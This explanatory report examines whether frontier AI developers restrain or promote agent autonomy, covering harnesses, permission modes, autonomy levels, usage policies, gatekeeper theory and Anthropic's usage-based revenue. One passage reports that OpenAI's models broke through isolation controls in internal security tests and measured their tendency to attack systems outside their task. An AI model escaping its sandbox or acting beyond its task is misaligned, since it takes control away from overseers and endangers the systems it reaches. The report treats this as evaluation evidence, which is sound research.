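# Do frontier AI developers restrain or promote the autonomy of AI agents?

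## What frontier developers control, and what counts as autonomy

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. People first used their models mainly to answer questions, but now also use them as agents, which are systems that take actions towards a goal, such as running code, browsing websites or sending messages. Autonomy is how far an agent acts without human direction or approval. A few companies supply the models behind most of the strong agents, so they can limit autonomy. They also earn money when customers give agents more work, so they have a reason to promote it. Whether they restrain or promote autonomy depends partly on what they control and partly on what counts as autonomy.

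### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Developers measure and bill that text in tokens, each roughly a short word. Turning a model into an agent takes additional software, and people disagree about when the result counts as an agent. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject and treated being agentic as a matter of degree. By this standard, a system is more agentic the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the more it plans and adapts by itself, and the more directly it acts. For example, a program that carries out a cyber intrusion alone is more agentic than a chatbot that advises a human hacker.

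The additional software is called a harness. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) describe its core loop, in which the harness sends the model a prompt, executes the action the model chooses, feeds the result back and repeats. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites Anthropic's summary of its coding agent, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

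Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight components, two of which directly affect autonomy. The sandbox determines which files, networks and programs an action can reach. The permission model determines which actions run automatically, which need the user's approval and which the harness blocks. Either can fail without the other. An agent inside an intact sandbox can still delete work it had no authority to touch, and approval rules cannot stop a process that has already escaped its sandbox.

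Anthropic and OpenAI write harnesses for their own models (Claude Code and Codex), but other companies, such as the code-editor firm Cursor, and academic groups also write harnesses. The choice of harness can greatly affect a model's performance, and it can also affect its conduct. On SWE-Bench Mobile, a test of 50 programming tasks, Gertler and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one outside harness and 12% in another. After OpenAI's models broke through isolation controls during internal security tests in July 2026, the company developed an evaluation that measured their tendency to attack systems outside their task. That tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran under a production harness and its instructions instead of the research set-up. This is a preliminary result from one evaluation, but it is reason enough to distrust claims about a model's behaviour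 that don't specify the harness.

A developer can refuse any request to a model that it keeps on its own servers or those of its cloud partners. If it releases an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, the numbers that training produces, and run the model without the developer's permission.

### Autonomy is not capability

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's makers design it to operate without the user's involvement. The paper separates autonomy from capability, which is how well the agent performs, and from agency, which it defines as the capacity to form and carry out an intention. Agency in this sense grows with the agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator, but does so all day in the background unwatched, has more autonomy and less agency than one that can browse, write files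 and run code but checks with its user as it goes.

Claude Code illustrates the separation clearly because the same model can run under several permission modes. Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes* lists them. In manual mode, the agent asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Another mode lets it edit files in the working folder without asking, and a planning mode has it propose changes without making them. In auto mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. In bypass mode, nearly all actions proceed without review. Auto and bypass are both forms of auto-approve, the general term for settings that let actions proceed without the user confirming each one.

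Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a decision for whoever builds the agent. The Claude Code example suggests that users also decide, since they can change the mode mid-session with a keystroke. In practice, autonomy depends on the model, the product and the user, and the autonomy users grant should be measured rather than inferred from the design.

### Five levels, from operator to observer

Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels by the role left to the user. Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and a programmer asks an agent for help with the bug.

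1. The user as operator. The programmer reads the error reports, decides where to look and directs the repair. The agent suggests lines of code or explains a function on request, and executes nothing that the programmer has not called for or approved.
2. The user as collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and the programmer edits it. They split the work: the agent reproduces the fault and writes tests, the programmer rewrites the payment code. Both can see how far the other has got, and the programmer can take over the agent's share at any moment.
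3. The user as consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, and comes to the programmer for knowledge and preferences. Should the shop block the second charge, or refund it afterwards? The programmer can answer, comment and ask for changes, but may have no means of taking over directly.
4. The user as approver. The agent decides for itself to block the charge, then writes and tests the repair. It interrupts the programmer only when it cannot proceed, or when it reaches a step that needs a signature, such as using the password to the live payment system.
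5. The user as observer. The agent finds the fault, repairs it, tests the repair and puts it into service, working around each obstacle on the way. The programmer can read the log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

In June 2025 the paper placed Microsoft Copilot at the operator level, OpenAI's Operator at the collaborator level, Google's Gemini Deep Research at the consultant level and the coding agent Devin at the approver level. Its examples of the observer level were two research systems, Voyager and The AI Scientist. Such scales have a long history. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels for rating companies' internal agents. It traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work and compares them with the engineering standard for self-driving cars.

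The levels describe the kind of involvement a user has but barely measure the amount. A programmer who confirms two hundred commands in an afternoon and one who confirms two are both approvers. A user can also approve an action without thinking about it. Feng and colleagues ask how to keep approval from becoming a rubber stamp. For example, they write that an agent that needs only a simple click from its user to start earning money on its own has risks close to those of an agent that needs no click.

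Measuring autonomy separately from capability is also harder than defining it separately. One proposed method is to run an agent on a set of tasks without help, then gradually add user involvement, first approvals and then advice, until the agent passes a chosen success rate. The involvement it needed determines its autonomy level. But a weak agent needs more help than a strong one whatever its developers intended, so the score partly reflects capability. A better way to judge developers' choices is to hold the model fixed and look at what the product lets it do unasked.

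### What a developer can decide, and for whom

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes three parties that could be held responsible for an AI agent. The model developer trains the model. The system deployer builds and runs the product around it, including the tools and the interface. The user starts the agent and gives it a goal. One company can have more than one of these roles. For a scheduling assistant on OpenAI's platform, for example, OpenAI is the model developer and shares the deployer's role with the firm that wrote the app.

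Shavit and colleagues give the example of a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys a plane ticket to Japan. The model developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have kept the agent from using the credit card, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues wanted at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, but made no strong recommendation about who that should be.

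They were more definite about precautions. They mainly expected the deployer to require approval for high-stakes actions, set time-outs that pause an agent until a person reauthorises it, and provide an off-switch that always works. They expected the model developer to make the agent cautious by default, for example by having it prefer the least disruptive way to reach a goal. They also foresaw that, because automatic monitoring costs money, deployers in a competitive market may cut it back to undercut each other on price.

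A frontier developer today holds six main controls, and they differ in how far they extend beyond its own products.

| Control | What the developer decides | Reach over agents that other firms build on its model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | What the model can do, and habits such as asking when a request is unclear | Full, though another firm's instructions can pull against those habits |
| Access terms | Which customers, countries and resellers get the model | Full |
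| Usage policy | Which uses are off limits, and where a human must review the result | Full on paper, weaker in enforcement |
| Prices | What each token, and so each hour of unattended work, costs | Full |
| Default settings | How often the agent asks if nobody changes anything | Little, unless the other firm uses the developer's harness |
| Its own agent products | Tools, permissions and interface | None directly |

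For an open-weight model only training is left, and whoever downloads the model can retrain it.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, covers even businesses that buy access through cloud providers and the end users of products that contain Claude. It also partly settles the question that OpenAI's team left open, in Anthropic's favour, by making whoever builds or deploys an agent responsible for keeping its actions within the policy. Anthropic can warn, slow down or cut off those who break the rules. Breaches are harder to detect, because Anthropic can see from traffic to the model what Claude produced, but not whether a qualified person read it before someone acted on it.

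A developer's default settings don't apply to every agent that runs on its model. Since August 2026 Anthropic has been making auto mode the default in its own coding agent (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Outside firms that build on its Agent SDK, a kit containing the same harness, start in manual mode unless they choose another. If a firm writes its own harness, neither default applies. So a developer that wanted all agents on its model to ask for approval more often would have to use training, contracts or price. Training gives no guarantee, since Shavit and colleagues conceded that a model developer cannot promise deployers how a model will behave.

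### Four things that pass for restraint

A developer may delay a model, limit who can use it, ban a type of use, or limit how independently the model acts. Only the last is directly about autonomy, though press coverage and company statements tend to call all four restraint or caution.

Delaying a model's release keeps everyone from using it for a while, but once it is released, customers can run it with as little supervision as the product allows. Limits on access govern who can use a model rather than how they use it. For example, security researchers and life scientists can apply to Anthropic's verification programs for looser safeguards, but acceptance doesn't indicate whether they will watch the agent while it works. A ban on a use, such as designing weapons, applies whether a person approves every step or none.

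These measures can still slow autonomy indirectly. More capable models make longer unsupervised tasks practical, so holding back a model also delays those tasks. But a company could delay a model and still ship it with auto-approve switched on, so a delay is weak evidence about the company's attitude to autonomy.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have rules about autonomy itself. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, forbid automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as medicine, credit, employment and critical infrastructure. OpenAI lists this among its banned uses, but the rule permits such automation with human review. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review medical, legal, financial and similar recommendations before they reach the individual concerned or take effect. It makes an exception for some wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an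 insurance claim.

Anthropic's new rules for machinery are even more relevant, because autonomy triggers them. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) attributes the revision partly to Claude having taken on "longer, more independent work" over the previous year. If hardware that could injure someone acts on Claude's output without human approval, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it at any time, and a controller that does not depend on the model must limit things like speed and force. This roughly corresponds to an observer with an off-switch on Feng and colleagues' scale. The rule allows a great deal of autonomy, with conditions. Neither company's list of sensitive areas includes ordinary programming, the field in which agents are furthest along.

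### Restraint and the protection of sales

Restraint here means that a company allows less autonomy than it could sell and loses something by doing so. Many restrictions don't qualify because they protect the company's own business.

In April 2026 Anthropic stopped customers from using their flat-rate Claude subscriptions to power outside agent tools such as OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) described the change as part of a struggle over costs, capacity and control. The Next Web (2026) reported that some users would have to pay up to 50 times as much as before, and OpenClaw's creator, who had joined OpenAI two months earlier, called the change a betrayal of open-source developers. Customers who paid by use could still run the same agents just as independently. In May, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts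 defectors* (2026), Anthropic let outside tools back onto its subscriptions, with a separate monthly credit. Because customers could avoid the April limit by paying more, it was in effect a price increase. It made unattended work more expensive, and some customers presumably ran their agents less as a result, but Anthropic gave up no sales to achieve that.

The bans on distillation (training one model on another's output) are harder to classify. OpenAI gives the safety reason that a copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. This concern is real and applies to agents as much as to chatbots. But OpenAI's ban covers only models meant as "alternatives to or substitutes for" its own, so the rule depends more on whether a model competes with OpenAI than on whether the model is dangerous. It would not cover an unsafe model that competed with nothing OpenAI sells.

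## The argument from few gatekeepers and the premise it needs

A company that restrains its agents gives up sales. People who expect restraint anyway often argue that only a few companies would have to agree to it. A chokepoint is a stage that few parties control and that most uses of a technology must pass through. A gatekeeper is a party that controls a chokepoint and can refuse passage or set conditions on it. The few developers whose models run most strong agents are gatekeepers by this definition.

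### The argument in premises

Supporters of this idea usually put forward parts of it. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Strong agents need frontier models.
2. Few firms supply frontier models.
3. Few firms can coordinate with one another, and outsiders can watch them.
4. So those firms can hold autonomy back.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how a developer can control the use of a model that it keeps on its own servers. The developer can decide who uses the model and for what, stop users from altering or copying it to escape those limits, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. For example, it could keep a language model out of medical diagnosis by vetting customers instead of removing medicine from the training data. Shevlane was concerned with misuse in general, but a developer could use the same controls to limit agents' autonomy. Proposals to license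 frontier developers, or to govern AI through the supply of advanced chips, would also apply control at a stage of AI production with few suppliers.

There is good evidence that few firms supply the models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent general-purpose agents as of the end of 2025. Almost all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, and the exceptions were mainly Chinese developers with models of their own. The index included only agents that attracted wide public interest or came from a large or prominent developer, so it leaves out small and obscure ones. Most firms chose a frontier model, but that doesn't prove that they needed one.

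Concentration also makes monitoring easier, because evaluators can focus on a handful of models. Staufer and colleagues found that frontier developers already disclose more than most. Only four agents in their index had their own safety reports, separate from those on the underlying model, and all four came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Of the index's 240 safety entries, 135 had no public information.

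The claim about coordination has less support. Four firms form six pairs and 100 firms form 4,950, so an agreement among four should be easier to negotiate and check. But competition law generally restricts rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, and firms that can easily coordinate on restraint could just as easily work together to resist regulation.

### The missing premise

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that a few firms could restrain autonomy. If four companies owned every bridge over a river, they could easily ban lorries, but they would have little reason to if lorries paid the highest tolls. The argument needs a further premise, that the gatekeepers want to restrain autonomy or that someone can make them do it.

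Shevlane allows for both possibilities, since structured access gives control to the developer "or those regulating the developer". An early example in the paper shows why the premise matters. OpenAI kept its GPT-3 models behind an interface partly because it feared misuse, such as mass-produced disinformation, and partly for commercial reasons. When safety and commercial interests favour the same control, we can't tell from a company's use of it which the company would put first if they conflicted.

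### Kraakman's conditions

Legal scholars were working on a similar problem long before AI agents existed. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they did not commit but could have prevented. The accountants and lawyers of a fraudulent company are typical cases, because they can disrupt the fraud by withholding their cooperation. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes Kraakman's four conditions for imposing such a duty:

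- There is serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter.
- Gatekeepers have no private incentive to prevent it, or too weak a one.
- Gatekeepers "can and will prevent misconduct reliably", whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

The argument fits AI imperfectly. Running an agent unattended is usually lawful and often useful, so the nearest thing to misconduct is a harmful degree of autonomy, such as letting an agent change hospital records with nobody checking. Kraakman was also writing about gatekeepers who are "not the primary authors or beneficiaries of misconduct", whereas a frontier developer often designs the agent as well as the model and earns money from the tokens the agent uses while running unattended.

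Penalties on the people who run agents would deter some of them. In *Individuals as Gatekeepers Against Data Misuse*, Hu (2021) explains that direct penalties work better on established organisations, which have reputations to protect, employees who may report them and money to pay damages. Such penalties work badly on people who hide their identity, live abroad or have few assets. A bank whose agents approve loans unsupervised is much easier to punish than an anonymous person running an agent at home. So Kraakman's condition about deterrence holds for only part of the market, and probably not for the customers who spend the most.

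Frontier developers have some private incentive to restrain agents, because accidents embarrass them and drive customers away. Supporters and critics of the optimistic argument disagree about whether this incentive is strong enough. If it is, there is little need for a legal duty. If the incentive is too weak, Kraakman's condition about incentives is met, but the small number of firms is little reassurance until somebody imposes the duty.

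The law can also weaken a gatekeeper's incentive to monitor. Zittrain recounts two American defamation cases about online services. In 1991 a court found CompuServe not liable, in the mistaken belief that it could not screen what its users posted. In 1995 another court held Prodigy, which did screen posts, to the heavier responsibilities of a publisher, and acknowledged that Prodigy might respond by becoming more passive. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision in 1996. But an AI developer that monitored its customers' agents closely could face the same problem if courts treated monitoring as acceptance of responsibility.

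The hardest condition to meet is that gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct. One reason is that developers have less control over products that other firms build. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets businesses build agents that run only on OpenAI's models. According to Staufer and colleagues, Breeze customers decide whether an agent's actions need approval, and agents that start automatically can run without approval. OpenAI could threaten to stop supplying HubSpot, but HubSpot could switch to another developer. Nine of the 30 agents in the index already let users choose between model providers.

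Hu notes that a wrongdoer can go to a gatekeeper who is less vigilant or easier to corrupt. An open-weight model removes the gatekeeper altogether. Zittrain gives a parallel from file sharing. The US Supreme Court's 2005 ruling against Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software, had no practical effect on how people obtained and used such software. Newer versions often had no central service for a court to shut down.

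Restraint is therefore reliable only if every developer with a good enough model refuses, and keeps refusing while its rivals are free to take the business. This standard is hard to meet, even for a company that sincerely wants to.

How hard detection is depends on what the gatekeeper has to detect. Zittrain relates that Kraakman distinguished three kinds of gatekeeper: whistleblowers, who alert the authorities; bouncers, who turn away people who fail a simple test; and chaperones, who know their clients well enough to monitor and influence them. AI developers already act as bouncers when they refuse to serve a country or close an account. Limiting autonomy calls for a chaperone, because two customers with identical accounts may supervise their agents very differently. In its own product, a developer can see which permission mode the customer has chosen. But Staufer and colleagues point out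 that in products like Breeze, the platform cannot anticipate every use and the business using it cannot inspect the model, so neither has complete information.

Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent third parties. A blanket limit on unattended work would burden customers who test their agents carefully as well as those who don't.

### AI developers as ordinary companies

Whether developers will restrain agents depends partly on what kind of organisation they are. In the first AI Agent Index, which covered 67 agents, 73% of the developers were companies. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025), written by one of that index's leaders, concluded that attempts to govern agents should account for the companies' incentives.

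People who work on AI safety often call OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind "labs". *stop calling them labs*, a self-described rant on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the word makes profit-seeking corporations sound harmless. Another post there, *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024), argues that only companies that maximise profit stay at the frontier. Its reasoning is that frontier AI requires enormous spending, which gives investors and computing suppliers great leverage over the developers, and these backers need to justify what they spend. The post concludes that people should place less hope in the companies' internal governance.

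The columnist Robert Armstrong took a similar view in April 2026, in the Financial Times' *AI companies are just companies*. He expects investors to push aside executives who are too cautious, and companies that put safety first to fall behind technologically. He accepts that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is sincere about avoiding harm, but thinks leaders' good intentions have no bearing on how conflicts between profit and safety turn out.

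As evidence of the pressure, Armstrong cites a report that OpenAI had missed internal targets for sales and users. The report moved the whole Nasdaq. The reaction shows that investors care a great deal about growth. It doesn't show that any board has dismissed an executive for being too careful with agents, and the claim that profit wins "every time" is stronger than the evidence.

Armstrong also says that profit and the common good usually coincide, and that companies pay for harm to others only when forced to. This suggests, more precisely, that companies will restrain autonomy when it endangers paying customers, because few people will buy an agent that might empty their bank account, but will be less careful when the harm falls on someone else.

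Some of Staufer and colleagues' findings fit this prediction. Four of the 30 agents were browser agents that asked for approval at risky steps such as logging in or paying, which protects the customer. Six agents made their traffic look like ordinary human browsing, which makes these agents harder for website owners to identify. These counts cover agent makers in general, so they are only weak evidence about frontier developers.

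### Agents that serve the platform

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, make a related argument about who will control agents. A platform company stands between users and what they are looking for, as Google does in search and Amazon in shopping, and takes a cut. Kapoor and colleagues expect the first successful agents to belong to such companies, or to AI developers such as OpenAI that want to become platforms. Platforms already have users and data on how those users work. They have spent billions on AI and want a return, and they have to build agents to keep newcomers from displacing them.

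These "platform agents" would serve the company's interests. A shopping agent could favour the company's own goods or those of its advertisers. If an agent knew its user as well as a close friend does, it could manipulate them more effectively than targeted advertising can today. Kapoor and colleagues also expect companies to use agents to enforce their rules on users.

If they are right, a company could control its agents tightly and still promote their autonomy. Each time a platform agent does a task unasked, the user compares fewer products and the company has more influence over the choice. The agent's greater autonomy would thus reduce the user's freedom. The company would gain from that autonomy through this influence as well as by charging for the agent's work.

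Kapoor and colleagues base this forecast on how search engines, shopping sites and social media developed, and don't measure how agents behave. They also say the forecast could fail if agents stay too unreliable or expensive for wide use, or if websites block them.

Kapoor and colleagues propose "agent advocates", which would act only for their users and run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. A small company could build one on a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic, but the supplier might change its strategy. They therefore think open-weight models are likely to be essential, along with public access to computing power. Their proposal would weaken the chokepoint, because many strong agents would no longer depend on a frontier developer's permission.

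Kapoor and colleagues concede that a decentralised system would be riskier. To make it safer, they propose credentials for agents and independent clearinghouses that would handle transactions between them. A clearinghouse would in effect be a new chokepoint, because its operator could turn away agents without credentials. The operator would also have less reason to promote autonomy than a company that sells the agents' work. But it would see only transactions, not, for example, what an agent did to its owner's files.

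### Independent lapses and a shared motive

How much it helps to have few firms depends on why a firm would abandon restraint. Suppose each firm has a 95% chance of holding back, and any lapse has causes specific to that firm, such as a careless product manager or a bad quarter. If customers can move to any firm that lapses, restraint works only when every firm holds back. For *n* independent firms, the probability of this is 0.95ⁿ, or about 81% for four firms and about 0.6% for 100.

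Suppose instead that all the firms face the same commercial pressure, so that either all of them resist it or none do. If the probability that they resist is 0.1, the chance that all of them hold back is 10%, whether there are four firms or 100.

Real firms would probably face both a shared pull and the risk of individual lapses. Let *s* be the probability that the industry resists the shared pull, and *p* the probability that each firm then avoids a lapse of its own. The chance that all *n* firms hold back is *s* × *p*ⁿ.

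| Reason for giving up restraint | All of 4 firms hold back | All of 100 firms hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Independent lapses (*p* = 0.95) | 81% | 0.6% |
| Shared pull (*s* = 0.1) | 10% | 10% |
| Both | 8% | 0.06% |

With both problems present, even a monopolist would hold back only 9.5% of the time. Raising *s* from 0.1 to 0.5 would give about a 41% chance that all of four firms hold back. The numbers are only illustrative, and the model is too strict in one respect, since a lapse matters less if the firm's model is much weaker than its rivals'. But it shows that having few firms protects against independent lapses, not against a shared motive.

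*Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, extends the theory of gatekeeper liability to cases in which each gatekeeper's ability to deter fraud depends on the others. A company that sells shares to the public typically needs an underwriter, an auditor and lawyers, and any of them can hinder a fraud by refusing to take part, so adding gatekeepers can make fraud harder. AI developers differ because a customer who wants a highly autonomous agent needs only one willing developer, and limits on autonomy therefore become easier to escape as the number of developers grows.

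### Three replies

Defenders of the optimistic argument can deny that all developers have the same motive, and developers do differ in some ways. Staufer and colleagues found public information on all eight of their safety topics for Claude Code, but on only one for the agents of Moonshot AI and Manus. But disclosure is a poor guide to restraint, since Anthropic has also been making auto mode the default in Claude Code.

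Different motives also make unanimous restraint less likely. If each of four firms had an independent 10% chance of wanting restraint, the chance that all four wanted it would be 0.01%. Different motives help only if restraint by some of the firms is worth something, for example because the restrained firm has the best model and customers will accept limits to use it.

A second reply is that one willing firm can set a norm that others follow. This reply rejects the assumption that every firm must want restraint from the start. If each firm again has an independent 10% chance of being willing, the chance that at least one is willing is about 34% with four firms and almost 100% with 100 firms. Having fewer firms therefore makes a willing leader less likely, although it may make the others easier to persuade.

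Some practices do spread between firms. Staufer and colleagues found that, by the end of 2025, 20 of the 30 agents supported the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its web requests so that websites could verify where they came from. Tool connections make an agent more useful to its owner, while signatures mostly help the websites it visits. The two practices may not have been available for equally long, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little reason to expect a norm to spread when it reduces firms' sales.

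The third reply is that governments can compel gatekeepers even if they are unwilling. This supplies the second half of the missing premise, and there are precedents. Van Loo (2020) describes large firms that already police other businesses because public authorities require them to.

The view of developers as ordinary companies supports this reply. Armstrong expects AI companies to maximise returns "up to the limits set by law", so changing the law should change their behaviour. He favours liability rules that put investors' money at risk. A legal limit would apply to every firm at once, which in the model means raising *s*. Having few firms helps here, because a regulator can inspect four companies far more easily than 100. But governments would have to want restraint, and they may share Amodei's concern about falling behind authoritarian states.

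## Why selling autonomy pays

Developers profit from autonomy mainly because customers pay for usage, and agents that work unattended generate a lot of it. Developers also need the revenue to pay for the many computers they have committed to. Liability, customers' complaints about cost and a shortage of computers give them reasons to limit autonomy, and under some conditions these outweigh the reasons to promote it.

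Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had to disclose its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It did so in its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

### Billing by the token

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, has a list price of $8 per million input tokens (the text the model reads) and $40 per million output tokens (the text it writes). Sending it 2,000 tokens and getting a 1,000-token answer costs 1.6 cents for the input and 4 cents for the output, or about 6 cents in total.

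Suppose an agent works on a large programming job and calls the model 200 times. On each call the harness sends an average of 100,000 tokens of instructions, files and earlier results, and the model writes 5,000 tokens. The run uses 20 million input tokens ($160) and 1 million output tokens ($40). It costs $200, about as much as 3,600 short answers. These token counts are assumptions, and real runs vary widely.

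The input is so large because the model retains nothing between calls, and the harness has to resend the record of the work at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record and the harness removes nothing, doubling a run from 100 steps to 200 roughly quadruples the total input, from about 5 million tokens to about 20 million. Harnesses can slow this growth by summarising older parts of the record.

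Developers charge less for repeated text because they can cache it, storing the results of processing it once. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* mentions a reduced rate for cached input on the previous model, Fable 5.1. On earlier Claude models, the cached rate was a tenth of the ordinary input price. If Fable 5.2 keeps the same ratio and 90% of the run's input comes from the cache, the 18 million cached tokens cost $14.40, the other 2 million input tokens cost $16 and the output still costs $40.

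| | Input tokens | Output tokens | List price | With 90% of input cached, at a tenth of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 2,000 | 1,000 | $0.056 | no repeated text |
| One long run | 20 million | 1 million | $200 | $70.40 |
| Ten long runs | 200 million | 10 million | $2,000 | $704 |

The total excludes any charge for writing text to the cache. If cached input cost half the ordinary price instead of a tenth, the run would cost $128. The discount saves the customer a lot of money, but even at $70 the run brings in over 1,200 times as much revenue as the answer.

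Requiring a user to approve an agent's actions limits how many tasks get done, though it hardly changes how many tokens each task takes. Suppose each of the 200 steps takes the agent 30 seconds, and the user takes another 30 seconds to notice and approve the request. The run then lasts 3 hours 20 minutes instead of 1 hour 40, and at list price the developer earns $60 an hour instead of $120. The user also has to stay at the desk and can follow only a few agents at once. With auto-approve, the same user can start ten runs and leave them unattended.

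Developers that bill by the token earn more when an agent wastes tokens, for example by repeating a failing test all night. Competition limits this, and developers advertise cheaper work. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that Opus 5.5 reduced customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer whose cost per task falls by 40% has to delegate two-thirds more tasks for Anthropic to earn the same revenue. As work gets cheaper, a developer's revenue therefore depends more on customers delegating more of it.

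### Prices set against wages

Companies usually budget for software as a monthly amount per employee. If an agent finishes a piece of work, they can instead compare its price with the much larger sum they would have paid a person to do it. In its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that knowledge workers produce more than $40 trillion of economic value each year. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO*, cautions that this is far more than the revenue available to companies that sell models.

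The comparison with wages works only if the agent needs little supervision. Suppose the $200 run does a job that would take a programmer eight hours, and the programmer costs the employer $100 an hour. If the programmer spends *s* hours supervising, the run is worth 100 × (8 − *s*) dollars to the employer. It is worth $600 with two hours of supervision and nothing with eight. With six hours it is worth $200, so the employer only breaks even. Each hour of supervision removed adds $100 to what the developer could charge, so autonomy can raise the price of a task as well as the number of tasks.

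Developers may also start charging by the completed task instead of by use. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes expects Anthropic to make this change. The developer would then pay for wasted tokens and failed attempts, giving it more reason to make agents reliable. It would still want customers to supervise less, because customers can order more tasks when each one takes less of their time.

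### Evidence from Anthropic's accounts

Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, when 80% of it came from usage-based sales. Growth then slowed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter, and thinks Anthropic had lost ground to OpenAI in the practical quality of its models.

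Large customers dominate. Franzen and Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, report these spending bands, in which each row includes the rows below it:

| Revenue from the customer, 12 months to 30 September 2026 | Number of customers |
|---|---|
| At least $100,000 | more than 11,900 |
| At least $1 million | more than 1,900 |
| At least $10 million | about 250 |

A year earlier, only about 950 customers had reached $100,000. The research firm Sacra reports that the 11,900 customers contributed an average of about $2.2 million each, for a total of $26.1 billion, or 74% of the year's revenue. About 40 million smaller customers contributed the rest.

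Net revenue retention was about 900%. This measure compares what a group of existing customers spends now with what the same group spent a year before, so these customers were spending about nine times as much. It is what one would expect if customers started by asking questions and went on to delegate work. But spending would also rise if more employees used Claude for ordinary chat, and many of these customers had only just begun buying. The figure leaves out individuals on the Pro and Max subscriptions, as 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* points out. (The title of this article, from a Chinese financial news site, means roughly "After reading the prospectus, I finally know why Anthropic doesn't care about users".)

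The most direct evidence about agents comes from spending on Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's plan for large organisations. In the third quarter of 2026, Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of Enterprise users on Claude Code spent about 20 times as much, or up to roughly $1,500 a month. 华尔街见闻 describes both groups correctly in the body of its article, but the summary attributes the gap to Claude Code users in general rather than the top 5%.

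So the gap compares the heaviest users of an agent with the average of everyone who doesn't use it. Part of the gap comes from picking the heaviest users, and programmers may also have more work that suits Claude than their colleagues do. A typical Claude Code user could spend far less than $1,500. Still, the comparison indicates how much an AI company might gain if office workers delegated the way the keenest programmers do. Anthropic is trying to get them to do so with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Rijo reports that Cowork spread faster after its release in January 2026 than Claude Code had at the same stage. In September Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chat application, so that users can move from a simple question to a long task in the same conversation.

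The accounts also give some idea of what strict enforcement would cost. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its usage policy or terms, according to Dina. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of about $33 billion. The estimate covers all breaches, and unsupervised agents may account for little of the total.

Figures for the other frontier developers are much sparser. The Information reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) reached $25 billion in February 2026, nearly four times the figure a year earlier. In July, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion a year and credited Claude Code with Anthropic's lead in making money from models. Neither figure separates agent revenue from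 chat revenue. Google sells its Gemini models alongside huge advertising and cloud businesses, so it depends less on token sales, and its total revenue is a poor measure of those sales.

### Switching costs once work is delegated

Franzen notes that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who have made no long-term commitment. A developer in this position has good reason to make it inconvenient to leave. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes lists the lack of commitments among the company's main hurdles and argues that Anthropic has to embed itself in customers' work until switching is almost impossible.

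Customers who delegate work to an AI agent find it harder to switch to a rival than customers who only ask a chatbot questions. A chatbot user can type the same question into a rival's website. A company that uses an agent to process invoices has written instructions for it, connected it to the accounting system, decided what it may do alone and learned which mistakes to look for. If the company changes models, it has to test much of this again. The employees who used to process invoices may also have moved to other jobs or lost practice.

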